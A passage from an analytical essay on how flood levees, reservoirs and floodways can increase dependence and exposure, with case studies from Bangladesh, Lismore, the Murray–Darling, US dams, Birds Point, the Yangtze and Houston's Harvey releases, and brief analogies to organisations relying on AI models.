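The gap in wealth is harder to interpret. A related 2019 study by Ferdous and colleagues found more investment and higher farm incomes in the protected areas. West-bank farmers in the survey grow three crops a year, while most on the east bank have cut back to one or two. Ferdous explains that people behind the embankment feel safe enough to invest in businesses and houses. However, the wealth figures include land, and the east bank loses more of it to erosion. More than half of the east-bank households had experienced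 erosion, compared with 30 percent on the west bank. Poverty rates on the two banks are also close. In the wider districts, the protected side had slightly more non-farm businesses than the other in 1971. That lead should have grown if the embankment attracted business, but by 2013 the two sides were almost level.

It is also a poor embankment. Maintenance has been sporadic, and the river broke through it in 2016, during the fieldwork. Smaller rivers and trapped rainwater also flood the land behind it. Households on both banks recalled a flood about every other year. Those on the west bank invest more than those on the east, but they still prepare for floods by building their houses on raised earth platforms.

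### Counting deaths and losses

In August 2017 the Jamuna rose higher than in any flood of the previous hundred years. Ferdous and colleagues compared death rates in four areas. In the countryside, the flood killed 3 people per 100,000 behind the embankment and 1 per 100,000 on the unprotected bank. In the towns, the rates were 2 per 100,000 in Sirajganj and 1 per 100,000 in less protected Gaibandha. Water covered 59 percent of the protected land and 55 percent of the unprotected land, so the extent of the flood does not explain the difference in death rates. Ferdous and colleagues suggest that protection had made people complacent.

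These rates rest on very few deaths. The protected rural area has about 111,000 people, so its rate works out to about three deaths, against one or two on the other bank. Sirajganj had about three and Gaibandha about one. A single capsized boat could have reversed either result. Ferdous and colleagues say that the differences are limited and that readers should use the results with caution. The areas also differed in other ways. About 75 percent of people in Gaibandha could read, compared with 63 percent in Sirajganj, and twice as many rural people had electricity behind the embankment as on the unprotected bank. The study did not measure how well anyone had prepared, so attributing the differences to complacency is a guess.

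A clear result for 2017 would still leave out the smaller floods that the embankment stopped. Ferdous and colleagues report that the protected areas lose more in severe floods and less in ordinary years, but they do not add the two together.

The household survey comes closer to measuring total losses. *The Costs of Living with Floods in the Jamuna Floodplain in Bangladesh* puts yearly losses of crops, homes and other assets at about $2,000 per household on the east bank, which has no embankment, and about $1,250 on the islands. These were the highest and lowest losses of the three areas. Households behind the embankment on the west bank had more than twice as much to lose as those on the east bank, but lost less on average.

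The result changes if we count losses by area. The west bank has nearly twice as many people per square kilometre, so even if each household there lost only as much as an island household, a square kilometre of the west bank would lose more than one on the east bank. A levee effect would produce this pattern, but the west bank was already twice as crowded in 1961, so the embankment may not be the cause. The loss figures come from memories going back half a century, and they include erosion. They are also not significantly related to the severity of the floods, which is a reason not to rely heavily on them.

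Flood deaths have fallen steeply in Bangladesh as a whole. The 1988 flood killed more than 3,000 people. The 2017 flood stood 22 centimetres higher at the Jamuna's main gauge and killed 147. Ferdous and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the decline to better forecasts and warnings, more education and people's own experience of floods. All four areas they studied had a warning system, so warnings protected people on both banks without making any piece of land look safe to build on.

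The policy brief *Tackling flooding in Bangladesh in a changing climate* (CCCEP, 2023) concludes that twentieth-century embankments were not fully effective and in places may have made flood-prone land look safer than it was. Recent governments have turned to "living with floods", which includes discouraging people from settling in the most dangerous zones. They are also altering or partly removing some 1970s embankments because these harmed livelihoods and ecosystems.

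But living with floods also harms people. Just over half of the surveyed households had not recovered at all from their losses to floods and erosion, and on the islands the figure was above 80 percent. One island farmer, Abdul Baki Khan, moved his family 13 times between 1978 and 2018 and lost all of his roughly nine hectares of land. Almost half of all surveyed households had moved at some point, nearly always because of erosion and usually less than five kilometres, since there was little free land to move to. Hallegatte's warning about bans on floodplain building applies here, because people who live on the islands for lack of other land will not leave just because officials discourage them from staying.

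### Flood plans in Lismore

Lismore had a reputation for coping well with floods. When the town centre flooded in 2001, many businesses avoided major losses because they acted on the warnings and had ways to raise or move their stock. In 2005 the town finished an A$21 million levee around the centre. The levee was low, built to hold back a flood with a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year. The river has about a 72 percent chance of topping such a levee at least once in twelve years, and it did so in March 2017, almost twelve years after the levee was finished.

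Just before this, in November 2016 and February 2017, Gissing and colleagues telephoned 50 of the roughly 400 flood-prone businesses in the centre to ask about the levee for *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (2018). Eighty percent had a plan for what to do in a flood, compared with 97 percent of the 73 businesses in a 2002 survey. If the samples were representative, chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

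Many of the plans that remained were also weak. Only 37 percent of the businesses had written theirs down, 63 percent of the plans had gone two years without an update, and 58 percent of businesses did not train their staff to use them. A firm's plan for losing access to its AI model could decay in the same way if the model never went down, until only one employee remembered the plan and nobody had tried it.

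Beliefs about the levee were more mixed. About 43 percent knew to expect a flood once every ten years on average, and 32 percent thought floods would be rarer. A third considered preparation less important than before the levee, though only 9 percent thought it unnecessary. One owner said it would take a flood "of biblical proportions" to reach the shop. Another had noticed people no longer packed up when a warning came. In a separate survey after the 2017 flood, 14 of 15 businesses said the community had become less prepared since the levee was built, but people who have just been flooded are likely to say so.

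A more serious problem with the comparison with 2002 is that the earlier interviews took place a year after the 2001 flood, when everyone remembered it, while the later ones came after about fifteen years without a flood in the centre. Some owners had never seen one. Fifteen years without a flood would probably have led plans to lapse even in a town with no levee. The lapse can be attributed to the levee only insofar as it kept floods out or gave people extra confidence. But the emergency service and the council had been urging businesses to make plans throughout this period, so the levee's effect could have been larger than the survey shows.

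A survey in Tasmania tested the link more directly. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) found that residents and businesses behind the city's levees knew little about the flood risk and were optimistic about their protection. Yet the suspected causes of the levee effect had no significant direct relationship with how well people had prepared, though the article says the relationship may be indirect. People can be badly prepared for reasons unrelated to a levee, such as lack of money or time, so poor preparation behind a levee does not show that the levee caused it.

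There is little evidence of extra building in Lismore. A four-storey office block had gone up in the centre on land empty for some fifty years, and the council was encouraging people to convert upper floors into homes. But Gissing and colleagues found no great demand from businesses to invest, probably because of the flood risk. The council wanted to revive the town's economy and had not explicitly tied its policy to the levee. It also proposed that a quarter of the floor area in any new building be at or above a set flood level.

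### The flood of 2022

On 28 February 2022 the river at Lismore reached 14.4 metres, more than two metres above the records from 1954 and 1974, according to Museums of History NSW's *The 2022 NSW Floods*. Lismore City Council's *Flood Response* (2022) says the water was nearly three metres higher than in 2017. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *New South Wales, 22 February onwards* records that the water poured over the levee and that a second flood followed within weeks.

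Museums of History NSW reports nine deaths across the state in February and March. The New Daily (2022) reports 13 deaths and about 4,000 destroyed homes in the floods that a state inquiry examined. Neither source gives separate figures for Lismore or for the area behind the levee.

A flood that far above the old record would have wrecked the town centre with or without a levee built for a 1 in 10 flood, so the disaster alone is not evidence of the levee effect. The levee could have made the damage worse only if it had led people to build more or prepare less. There was little sign of extra building. The survey that found fewer flood plans was done before the 2017 flood, which reminded the whole town of the danger, and nobody has shown that businesses were still complacent five years later.

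The New Daily reports that Human Rights Watch interviewed 23 survivors in Lismore, who pointed to another cause. They blamed state and local authorities for inadequate flood warnings and evacuation. Warnings matter more as the water rises, because people have little other protection once it passes the levee's limit.

The state inquiry made 28 recommendations, including an overhaul of Resilience NSW, the agency that led the emergency response. In October 2022 the state and federal governments announced voluntary buybacks for the most exposed homes in the region and help for other owners to raise or refit their houses. A buyback permanently reduces exposure as long as nobody builds on the land again.

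After the river overtopped Lismore's levee, Risk Frontiers, a consultancy that studies natural disasters, reported that residents and business owners were unhappy at how long the levee had kept floodwater trapped in the town centre, and that some suggested raising it. Gissing and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each failure brings calls for a higher levee.

### When the second disaster is bigger

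Single towns can't show how often protection fails to keep losses down, so a larger comparison is useful. In *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) compared 45 pairs of disasters, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. For each pair, they scored how four things changed between the first event and the second: the severity of the event, the number of people and amount of property in its path, the vulnerability of those people (how easily they were harmed), and the total impact. They scored each change on a five-point scale from a large decrease to a large increase.

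Vulnerability fell in 80 percent of the pairs, so people usually learn from a disaster. Whether damage also fell depended heavily on the severity of the second event. It did less harm than the first in 20 pairs. It was milder in ten of these, about as severe in eight, and more severe in only two. Those two were the floods caused by heavy rain in Barcelona in 1995 and 2018, and the Danube floods in Austria and Germany in 2002 and 2013. Kreibich and colleagues credit these two successes to better governance and heavy investment in several kinds of protection at once.

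Neither exception involved a second event much more severe than the first. When the second event was much more severe, the damage was almost always greater and never smaller. Kreibich and colleagues explain that such events exceeded what managers had planned for, such as the design levels of levees and reservoirs.

The eight pairs of equal severity are the best evidence here that protection can reduce the harm from a disaster it does not prevent. Vulnerability fell in all eight, though in five of them exposure fell too, which would have reduced the damage anyway. But in Jakarta, exposure rose sharply between the floods of 2002 and 2007 and the second flood still did less harm, so more building does not have to mean more damage.

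The pairs are weaker evidence on whether protection makes people worse off. Exposure rose in 12 of the 13 pairs where the second disaster did more harm, as the levee effect predicts, but it would also have risen in any growing city, and the study did not try to separate the levee effect from ordinary growth. Each pair also requires two disasters, so if a levee holds back every flood for sixteen years, the data omit the damage it prevented and count the one flood that gets over it as a failure. The earlier break-even calculation depends on those omitted floods.

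## Dams, reservoirs and growing dependence on them

Levee studies mostly count houses, people and deaths, which indicate how much is exposed to flooding but not how far people have reorganised their work around the levees' protection. Reservoirs offer better evidence on dependence, because officials often record how much water people use, and a long drought shows what happens when the supply runs short.

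Di Baldassarre, Wanders and colleagues (2018), in *Water shortages worsened by reservoir effects*, describe two ways that reservoirs can undo their own benefits. In a supply–demand cycle, new supply lets people use more water, until the shortage returns and they call for another reservoir. In the reservoir effect, people rely so heavily on stored water that a drought does more damage when the water runs out.

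Either can happen without the other. Suppose a farming district uses 100 units of water a year. In a dry year the river supplies 70 and local wells supply 20, so the farms are 10 short. The district builds a reservoir that can add 30 units a year for two dry years before it runs out. With no shortages, the farmers let the wells silt up and drop their water-saving habits. A two-year drought now causes no shortage, but in the third year of a longer drought the farms are 30 units short. Without the reservoir they would have been 10 short in each of the three years, so the total shortfall is the same but it all comes in one year. This is the reservoir effect, and it occurs here even though the farms never use more than 100 units a year.

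To illustrate the supply–demand cycle, suppose the farmers keep their wells but plant more land until they need 130 units a year. In the first dry year they are 10 units short, just as they were before the reservoir, and they want a second reservoir.

### How the models work

Researchers often study these patterns with simple feedback models, in which each year's result changes the next year's behaviour. A typical flood model tracks the level of protection, the number of people on the floodplain and the memory of past floods. Losses from a flood make people more aware of the danger, so they build less or raise the levee. Awareness then fades in years without floods, and building increases again. Drought models are much the same, with demand for water in place of building.

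*The influence of irrigated agriculture, urbanisation and water scarcity on human-water system dynamics* (2025) applies a model of both floods and droughts to two neighbouring river catchments in New South Wales. For farmers who irrigate, the loss from a shortage, *L*, is the square of the share of their demand that goes unmet. A 10 percent shortage counts as 0.01 and a 30 percent shortage as 0.09, so in the example above the single bad year does three times as much harm as the three mild ones together. Awareness of drought, *A*, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at each step:

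new *A* = *A* + *L*(1 − *A*) − *μA*,

where *μ* is the rate at which people forget. Say they forget 5 percent a year. In a district that is 10 percent short every year, awareness settles at about 0.17. If a reservoir then ends the shortages, awareness falls to about 0.06 over the next twenty years.

In the model, farmers cut their demand towards a minimum if awareness has risen over the past year. If awareness has fallen, their demand recovers towards a maximum, which is a fixed share of the reservoir's capacity.

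### A larger dam on the Lachlan

Wyangala Dam supplies irrigators along the Lachlan River, which runs inland through dry farming country. In 1971 engineers raised the dam, more than tripling its capacity from 375 to 1,220 gigalitres (a gigalitre is a billion litres). The Australian study compared one run of the model with the raised dam and one without it.

In the run without the dam raise, demand for irrigation water peaked in the 1960s, and later droughts kept it from growing further. In the run with the raise, farmers had two decades of fairly secure profits, and their demand grew until the early 1990s. The Millennium Drought of 2000–2010 then caused heavy losses in both runs, especially the one with the larger dam. By the end, the cumulative score for lost profit was 107 with the raise and 110 without it, and the score for losses from shortages was 30 in both.

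These scores measure losses relative to the farmers' demand or the dam's capacity. Because irrigation grew much more with the larger dam, the same score means a much larger loss in absolute terms. But the larger industry also produced more in good years, which the scores leave out. The runs suggest that raising the dam made irrigators hardly any more secure over the whole period. They do not show that irrigators would have been better off without the raise, and people in the towns had smaller shortages with the larger dam.

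Part of the model's apparent finding is also built into its assumptions. Its ceiling on demand is proportional to the dam's capacity, so tripling the capacity triples the ceiling. The study supports this assumption by comparing the simulated growth in demand with records from 1987 to 2000, but water was plentiful for much of that time and government policy favoured irrigation. The simulated and real water levels in the dam have a correlation of 0.88, but this mostly tests whether the model adds up inflows and outflows correctly.

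The model includes only half of the supply–demand cycle. More supply raises demand, but higher demand never leads to more supply, because the researchers entered the 1971 raise by hand. Recent droughts in both catchments did prompt calls for more storage, but governments turned them down. New South Wales rejected a plan to add 650 gigalitres to Wyangala because of its poor return and the damage it would do downstream.

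Researchers can use a model like this to show that a feedback is strong enough to produce a pattern, and which assumptions the pattern depends on. To show that the feedback actually produced the pattern, they need to know what would have happened without the extra water.

### Would demand have grown anyway?

Groundwater offers the best comparison. The Ogallala aquifer lies under the American Great Plains, and until the Second World War farmers could barely use it, since a windmill pump could water only about five acres. Better pumps and sprinklers then made large-scale irrigation possible, but only for farmers directly above the aquifer. In *The Evolving Impact of the Ogallala Aquifer*, Hornbeck and Keskin (2011) compared counties over the aquifer with similar nearby counties in the same state and on the same kind of soil. In 1935 both groups irrigated about the same share of their land.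 By 1978 the share was 11.3 percentage points higher over the aquifer.

General growth in the region should have affected both groups, so it does not explain the gap. Population does not explain it either, because access to the aquifer had no detectable effect on how many people lived in a county. Farmers first used the water on the corn and wheat they already grew. Later they planted more corn, which needs more water than wheat and suffers more in a drought.

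From 1958 to 1975, the aquifer gave the counties above it a 34 to 45 percent advantage in corn yields over nearby counties when drought was one standard deviation worse. From 1976 to 1993, that advantage was mostly gone. Farmers without the aquifer had kept using methods suited to drought, and by the end their yields were no more sensitive to it than those of their heavily irrigated neighbours.

In this case, the new water supply did create demand, which offset roughly all of the protection against drought but no more than that. Yields over the aquifer ended up about as sensitive to drought as yields elsewhere, while farm revenues were higher. Because farmers planted more corn, a bad drought could destroy more of it. A reservoir might leave farmers more exposed to drought than the aquifer does, because one drought hardly lowers the Ogallala but can empty a reservoir just when farmers need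 it.

Farmers can overuse an aquifer without being complacent, because water moves through it and what one farmer leaves mostly goes to others. Federal tax rules add to the problem by letting irrigators deduct the falling water level as a loss. The World Bank's *Uncharted Waters* describes a similar problem in many dry regions, where free irrigation water encourages farmers to grow rice and sugarcane that the local climate cannot support in a drought. It recommends water prices, tradable water rights and limits on total use. It also notes that irrigation usually protects farmers from erratic rain, so these regions are exceptions, though common ones.

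*Clash of Drought Narratives*, a 2024 simulation study of small reservoirs in semi-arid Brazil, gives a more favourable picture of storage. The simulated reservoirs raised local farm output by up to five times and reduced the need for emergency water deliveries by truck, though possibly at the expense of large reservoirs downstream.

In Sydney, the rival explanation fits the evidence better. Total water use rose quickly after the city finished Warragamba Dam in 1960, but use per person rose only slightly over the next decade. The Australian study attributes most of the growth in total use to migration and the post-war baby boom. Use per person has fallen since the city introduced water restrictions in the 1990s, and a desalination plant built in response to the Millennium Drought has not raised it again.

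Sydney still depends on the dam for up to 80 percent of its water, so a city can come to depend on a supply even if that supply did not create its demand. The restrictions seem to have limited the danger. In the simulation, Sydney got through the Millennium Drought without a shortage when officials cut use early, as they did in reality, but suffered serious shortages when people saved water only after running short. The early cuts deliberately kept people in the habit of saving, as small shortages had once done by accident.

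### Taking the water back

Dependence matters most when someone tries to reduce the supply. Governments in the Murray–Darling Basin, which includes the Lachlan, have tried for decades to return water from irrigation to rivers and wetlands. They have bought back water rights, capped withdrawals and required dams to release water for the environment. Irrigators lobby hard against the cuts, and governments have steadily lowered the amount they aim to recover. In the Lachlan, the Australian study finds little sign that environmental releases changed how much water farmers wanted.

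One government programme made the problem worse. It paid for more efficient irrigation equipment in return for part of the water farmers saved. Irrigation became more profitable, so farmers extended it to more land. Many also switched from annual crops such as cotton, which they could leave unplanted in a dry year, to almond trees, which need water every year. Similarly, a company that has rebuilt its work around an AI model needs that model to keep running.

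Farmers can adapt to losing water if they have time. The counties around the Ogallala aquifer show that farming on the Great Plains can withstand drought without the aquifer's water. From their estimates, Hornbeck and Keskin predict that corn will become more sensitive to drought as wells run dry, but that this will pass as farmers adopt their neighbours' methods. They also estimate that the value of the aquifer's water, as reflected in land prices, fell from $26 billion in 1974 to $9 billion in 2002, which suggests that buyers expected the decline. Farmers who rely on an aquifer have decades of warning, far more time than users of two Claude models had to find a substitute when an order shut those models down in June 2026.

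### Houses below the dam

People also depend on a dam not to fail. American regulators rate each dam by the harm its failure would do. If a low-hazard dam failed, it would probably kill nobody and cause little damage. A significant-hazard dam could cause serious damage but probably no deaths, and a high-hazard dam would probably kill people. The rating does not depend on the dam's condition, so a sound new dam above a town is rated high hazard, while a crumbling one in empty country may be rated low.

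A dam's rating can therefore rise when someone builds houses below it, even if the dam itself hasn't changed. Engineers call this hazard creep. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO) explains in *The hazard classification of a dam can change over time (hazard creep)* that the new rating usually brings stricter rules. For example, the rating affects the size of the spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past the dam. A low-hazard dam's spillway is commonly large enough for a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, while a high-hazard dam's spillway generally needs to handle the probable maximum flood, which is far rarer.

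The effect of new houses below a dam on expected loss depends on whether the owner enlarges the spillway. Suppose a flood too big for the old spillway would destroy the dam and do $1 million of damage to farmland. If the chance of such a flood is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. New houses raise the damage to $50 million and the expected loss to $500,000 a year. If the owner then enlarges the spillway so that only a 1 in 10,000 flood would overwhelm it, the expected loss falls to $5,000 a year, half of what it was before the houses were built.

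But the owner usually has to pay for the work and may have had no say over the houses. Informed Infrastructure's *Dam Infrastructure Faces Off With Climate Change and Limited Funding* points out that the agency approving a new development often doesn't own the dam above it. ASDSO suggests making developers share the cost, restricting building in the area a failure would flood, or telling buyers that their house is below a dam, which many don't know. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), about 1,000 of the 11,000 small dams the US Department of Agriculture had helped build needed upgrades in 2013 because of development downstream.

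### How many dams, and why the number rises

The Army Corps' national inventory held 91,875 dams in 2024, including 16,583 high-hazard dams, according to ASDSO's *Dam Safety in the States* (2024). ASCE (2025) puts the number of high-hazard dams at more than 16,700. The number of state-regulated high-hazard dams rose from 9,525 in 2005 to 13,421 in 2023, an increase of 41 percent.

Officials reclassify a dam when new building downstream raises its hazard, so the rise in high-hazard dams cannot be split neatly between building and reclassification. The more useful distinction is between ratings that rose because people built new houses and ratings that rose because officials looked more closely at existing ones. ASCE says that high-hazard dams have increased by 20 percent since 2012, "driven mostly" by development downstream, but gives no exact share. In Colorado, an official told NS Energy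 that hazard creep had added about 80 high-hazard dams in ten years.

Record-keeping has clearly affected the national count of high-hazard dams. ASCE (2009) reported 15,237, over 3,300 more than in 2007, and attributed the increase to new building. The count later reached 16,700, a 20 percent rise since 2012, which implies that there were about 13,900 in 2012, some 1,300 fewer than in 2009. Builders are very unlikely to have put houses below 3,300 more dams in two years, and people are even less likely to have then cleared the land below 1,300 of them. ASDSO (2016) says that better data collection had enlarged the inventory. The Associated Press found that some of the rise in high-hazard dams in poor condition came from states inspecting more dams and reassessing the danger to newer developments. Building is probably still the main reason for the long-term rise, but these figures don't measure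 its share.

They also cannot show that the dams attracted the houses. Many dams store water for farms or towns and do little to protect the land below them from floods, so suburbs may have spread towards them for other reasons. The levee effect is more plausible where a dam was meant to control floods. GAO's *Watershed Dams* (2025) describes nearly 12,000 such dams built with federal help, mostly between 1954 and 1980. Most were low hazard at first, but many now have higher hazard ratings because of homes and businesses downstream.

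About 140,000 people live on the floodplain below Warragamba Dam. Many believe that the dam prevents major floods, although its operating rules do not allow officials to manage it for that purpose. In a 2018 survey, 67 percent of respondents had done nothing to prepare for a flood. The area had also gone almost thirty years without a major flood, which could explain much of the lack of preparation, as it could in Lismore.

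Officials could make the dam more useful against floods by keeping the water lower to leave room for a sudden inflow. But if the forecast flood never came, Sydney would have given up water it might need in the next drought. The city's dependence on the dam for drinking water makes it harder to use it to protect the people downstream.

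## Flood defences that work only if officials open them

Some flood defences do more harm when used than Warragamba Dam would, because they protect one place by flooding another. A floodway is land beside a river that officials flood on purpose to lower the water elsewhere. Officials face a similar choice with the gates of a flood-control reservoir, since shutting them holds water on the land upstream and opening them sends it to people downstream. The official in charge has to harm some people to protect others, and so would an official who shut down an AI system that hospitals were using.

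If people move onto land meant for flooding, opening the defences does more damage. The threshold for opening them therefore rises too, unless the places they protect grow just as fast.

### The levee at Birds Point

Cairo, Illinois, is where the Ohio River meets the Mississippi. The Birds Point–New Madrid floodway, 130,000 acres of farmland behind a levee, lies across the Mississippi in Missouri. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps’ Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* explains that Congress authorised the floodway in 1928 as an emergency outlet for the river. In a bad flood, the Army Corps of Engineers can blow up the levee to let the river onto the farms. The operating plan set the threshold for this at 61 feet on Cairo's river gauge and left the decision to the president of the Mississippi River Commission, after consulting the head of the Corps.

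The government had bought the right to flood this land decades earlier. Experts cited by St. Louis Public Radio (2011) said deeds in the floodway include a flowage easement, a permanent right to flood land that someone else owns. The easement allows the Corps to breach the levee under certain conditions.

The Corps had last used the floodway in 1937. On May 1, 2011, with the river at Cairo at a record 61.1 feet and still rising, Major General Michael Walsh had to decide whether to use the floodway again, the Southeast Missourian (2012) reports. Missouri's attorney general had gone as far as the US Supreme Court to stop him, without success. Walsh announced on May 2 that he would use it, and crews set off the first explosion at 10:03 that night. The river near Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour, according to USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*.

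ProPublica and Reveal reconstructed that week and found that the Corps waited several critical days before following its plan. They concluded that the delay and indecision caused millions of dollars in avoidable damage.

The delay may have happened because the floodway was in Missouri and Cairo was in Illinois. Missouri's officials answered to the people whose farms would be flooded, and had little reason to weigh that damage against the danger to Cairo. Growth inside the floodway is a poor explanation, because the area was still farmland with about 200 residents, while Cairo had 2,800.

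Despite the easements, landowners sued for compensation within days. Their lawyer argued that the Corps had no easement over the affected property, and farmers said they had never signed the easements. An easement usually binds later owners whether or not they signed it, so the farmers' objection is weak, but the lawyer's would be serious for any land the easements did not cover.

Satellite images in NASA's *Floodwaters Retreat from Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011) show that the water had receded by early June, although St. Louis Public Radio reported in mid-June that many acres were still under water. The St. Louis Beacon's *Birds Point floodway mired in mucky water, legal challenges* (2011) reports that the Corps considers the operation a success and maintains that it saved billions of dollars. KRCU Public Radio's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013) puts the damage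 prevented at $234 billion, but that figure covers the Corps' whole system of levees and floodwalls during the flood.

### Half a metre over the limit at Jingjiang

In August 1998, officials on the Yangtze faced a similar choice, but with far more people living on the land they might flood. The Jingjiang flood diversion area is a plain in Hubei province, upstream of the city of Wuhan and beside one of the most dangerous stretches of the river. The Christian Science Monitor's *As Yangtze Rises, China Must Choose* describes officials considering whether to flood land like this to spare heavy industry downstream.

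The rules tied the decision to the river's level at the nearby city of Shashi. The Independent reported during the flood that the rules would permit diversion once the river reached a set level. NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, gives that level as 44.67 metres but says the plan required the gates to open. Officials who kept the gates shut were using their discretion if the rules only permitted diversion, but breaking their own plan if the rules required it.

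According to NTD, about 330,000 people and 18,000 cows left the area within 16 hours, and residents moved out on both August 12 and August 16. On the morning of August 17, the river reached 45.22 metres, 55 centimetres above the limit. The gates stayed shut, and the main embankment held.

Settlement in the Yangtze's flood diversion areas may have made officials less willing to open them. Probe International (1998), a group critical of large dams, called population growth in these areas since the 1954 flood "unrelenting" and named Jingjiang as an example. Moving 330,000 people is expensive even if the area is never flooded, and flooding their homes and fields would have cost much more. Zhao Chunming, a senior flood-control official, told reporters that officials would try not to divert water "unless it is absolutely necessary".

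But the forecast alone could have led to the same decision. A river half a metre over the limit for a few hours is less likely to break an embankment than one that stays there for a week. If officials expected the water to fall soon, they could reasonably have kept the gates shut even if far fewer people had lived on the plain. They also remembered 1954, when the Yangtze floods killed nearly 150,000 people and engineers deliberately flooded the rural areas where most of the victims lived. That would have made officials reluctant to open the gates again, regardless of how the population had changed since.

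The evacuation makes growth a somewhat weaker explanation, because once people had left, opening the gates would mainly have harmed property and livelihoods rather than killed people. Growth must have increased that harm, but it could have changed the decision only if the embankment's chance of failing was close to the threshold for opening the gates, and nobody has shown that it was. The embankment held, but that does not prove the decision was right, because an embankment with a 20 percent chance of failing will hold four times out of five.

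### Houses inside two Houston reservoirs

The Houston record is much fuller because lawsuits brought decades of the Corps' internal papers into court. The Corps finished Barker Dam in 1945 and Addicks Dam in 1948, about 17 miles west of the city centre. Their reservoirs are dry except in storms, when they hold water to keep a river called Buffalo Bayou from flooding Houston.

The Corps designed the dams to withstand a storm of 31.4 inches of rain, but bought only the land that a smaller storm would flood, plus a margin. According to *In re Upstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (Lettow, 2019), a US Court of Federal Claims ruling, the Corps reasoned that the interest saved by not buying the rest would exceed the probable damage from larger storms, because the land was pasture and rice fields. Much of the land the government did buy cost $5 to $10 an acre. When Hurricane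 Harvey struck in 2017, the government's land could hold only about half of the reservoirs' full capacity.

From the late 1970s, houses spread across the rest. In 1973, one of the Corps's engineering chiefs had already suggested that staff develop a rationale for flooding private land without any legal right to do so. An inspection report the next year predicted that development would eventually force the government to flood the area in a severe storm. In the 1980s, the Corps nevertheless let developers extend drainage channels onto its land, which made building easier and brought stormwater into the reservoirs faster.

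In 1992 the Corps estimated that the largest possible flood would reach more than 4,000 buildings and do $245 million of damage. Three years later it considered buying houses or easements, but decided the benefits would not justify the cost. By the time Harvey hit, around 14,000 homes stood inside the reservoirs, and more than a third of them flooded, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

The dams held water on the land where these houses stood and gave them no protection, so this was not a levee effect in the usual sense. Houston was growing, and nothing stopped developers from building there. Using a safeguard can therefore become more harmful even if the safeguard never made anybody feel safer.

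### From seven days to fifty-three

Development downstream, where the dams did protect people, limited how the Corps could use the gates. *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (Smith, 2026) traces how much water the Corps planned to release in ordinary operation. The last column of the table shows how long the reservoirs would take to empty at a constant rate, with no more rain, if water had filled all the government's land.

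| Period | Highest planned release from both dams (cubic feet per second) | Days to empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 15,700 | 7 |
| From the late 1940s | 7,900 | 13 |
| From 1963 | 6,000 | 18 |
| From 1984 | 2,000 | 53 |

In its 2012 operating manual, the Corps called this its chief problem in running the reservoirs, and blamed "encroachment" for the bayou's shrinking capacity to carry water without causing damage. By the 1970s, a flow above 3,000 cubic feet per second could flood people's ground floors. The Corps considered buying land downstream too, but judged the cost "astronomical".

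Besides building, another cause was the lack of a canal to carry extra water away to the south. The Corps dropped the canal from the original plan because of development and local objections to how it would look. Without it, everything the dams released had to go down the bayou.

Slower draining also makes the reservoirs more likely to be partly full when the next storm comes. By 2009, nine of the ten highest water levels at Addicks and eight of the ten highest at Barker had occurred since the early 1990s. Faster runoff from new streets and a run of heavy storms may explain some of this. Still, houses below the dams made it harder to empty the reservoirs, which raised the risk of flooding for the houses above them.

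Houston was growing fast, so the ruling cannot show how many of the downstream houses were there because of the dams. That number hardly matters for judging whether the gates became harder to open, because flooding does the same damage to a house regardless of why it was there.

### Hurricane Harvey

On August 25, 2017, forecasters expected the water to spread beyond government land within three days. The Corps shut the gates, as its manual required. The next day it still did not expect to have to release water during the storm. On August 27 the forecast changed, and soon after midnight the Corps began opening the gates.

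The Corps' district commander, Colonel Lars Zetterstrom, gave the order, but the manual had largely determined the decision in advance. Once the water reached 101 feet at Addicks or 95.7 feet at Barker and was still rising, staff were to follow a schedule that set the release by the water's height and how fast it was rising. On August 30 the two dams together released 13,800 cubic feet per second, almost seven times the ordinary limit. The releases continued until September 16.

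Arnold and Virginia Milton, who had lived downstream since 1978, told the court that their home had never flooded before. Mr. Milton came back by boat to find water up to his chest. Another owner, Jana Beyoglu, had thought the dams were there to provide clean water.

About 154,000 homes flooded across Harris County, but it is hard to say how many of them the releases flooded, because the rain alone would have flooded many of those along the bayou. The government argued that the owners who sued would have had more water in their homes if it had never built the dams. The owners compared their losses with what would have happened if the gates had stayed shut, and on that comparison the court agreed that the releases had made their flooding worse.

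### The use threshold in Houston

The Houston figures give a rough estimate of the use threshold for holding water on private land upstream. A court awarded six of the flooded upstream owners $454,535 in total, an average of about $76,000 each. A third of 14,000 homes is about 4,700, so at that average the flooding cost about $350 million. A Corps engineer testified that the dams had prevented about $7 billion of damage downstream. Dividing $350 million by $7 billion gives a threshold of 5 percent.

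This threshold is probably too low, because the reservoirs could have prevented some of the damage using government land alone. If private land accounted for only half of the benefit, the threshold would be 10 percent. Six owners are also a small sample, and an appeal court later threw out parts of their awards. But with record rain already falling, a disaster downstream was close to certain, so on any of these figures the Corps was right to hold the water.

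The threshold can also be estimated for the 1940s. The private land that the reservoirs might flood covered a little over 8,000 acres, worth about $80,000 at $10 an acre. The 1935 flood did $2.5 million of damage in Houston. Even if flooding had made the land worthless, the threshold would have been about 3 percent. Pasture recovers from a flood, and a storm big enough to reach that land would have done more damage downstream than the one in 1935, so the true threshold was probably well below 1 percent.

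The cost of use had therefore grown more than 4,000-fold by 2017, even with a high figure for the 1940s. The threshold rose much less, because the damage the dams could prevent had grown about 2,800-fold. Inflation raised both figures and does not affect their ratio.

Officials decided separately to open the gates, to protect the dams themselves. The Corps estimated that a dam failure would have done about $21 billion of damage and put 600,000 lives at risk. Assuming the releases did $1 billion of damage, the chance of failure needed to justify opening the gates was just under 5 percent on property alone, and far lower once lives are counted.

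The owners argued that there was no real emergency, so they did not need to dispute that sum. The release rule was part of the ordinary operating manual, both sides agreed that the Corps had not been acting under its emergency plan, and each dam had spillways at its ends to let excess water flow around it. If the chance of failure was close to zero, even a very low threshold would not justify the releases.

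### Who pays for a deliberate flood

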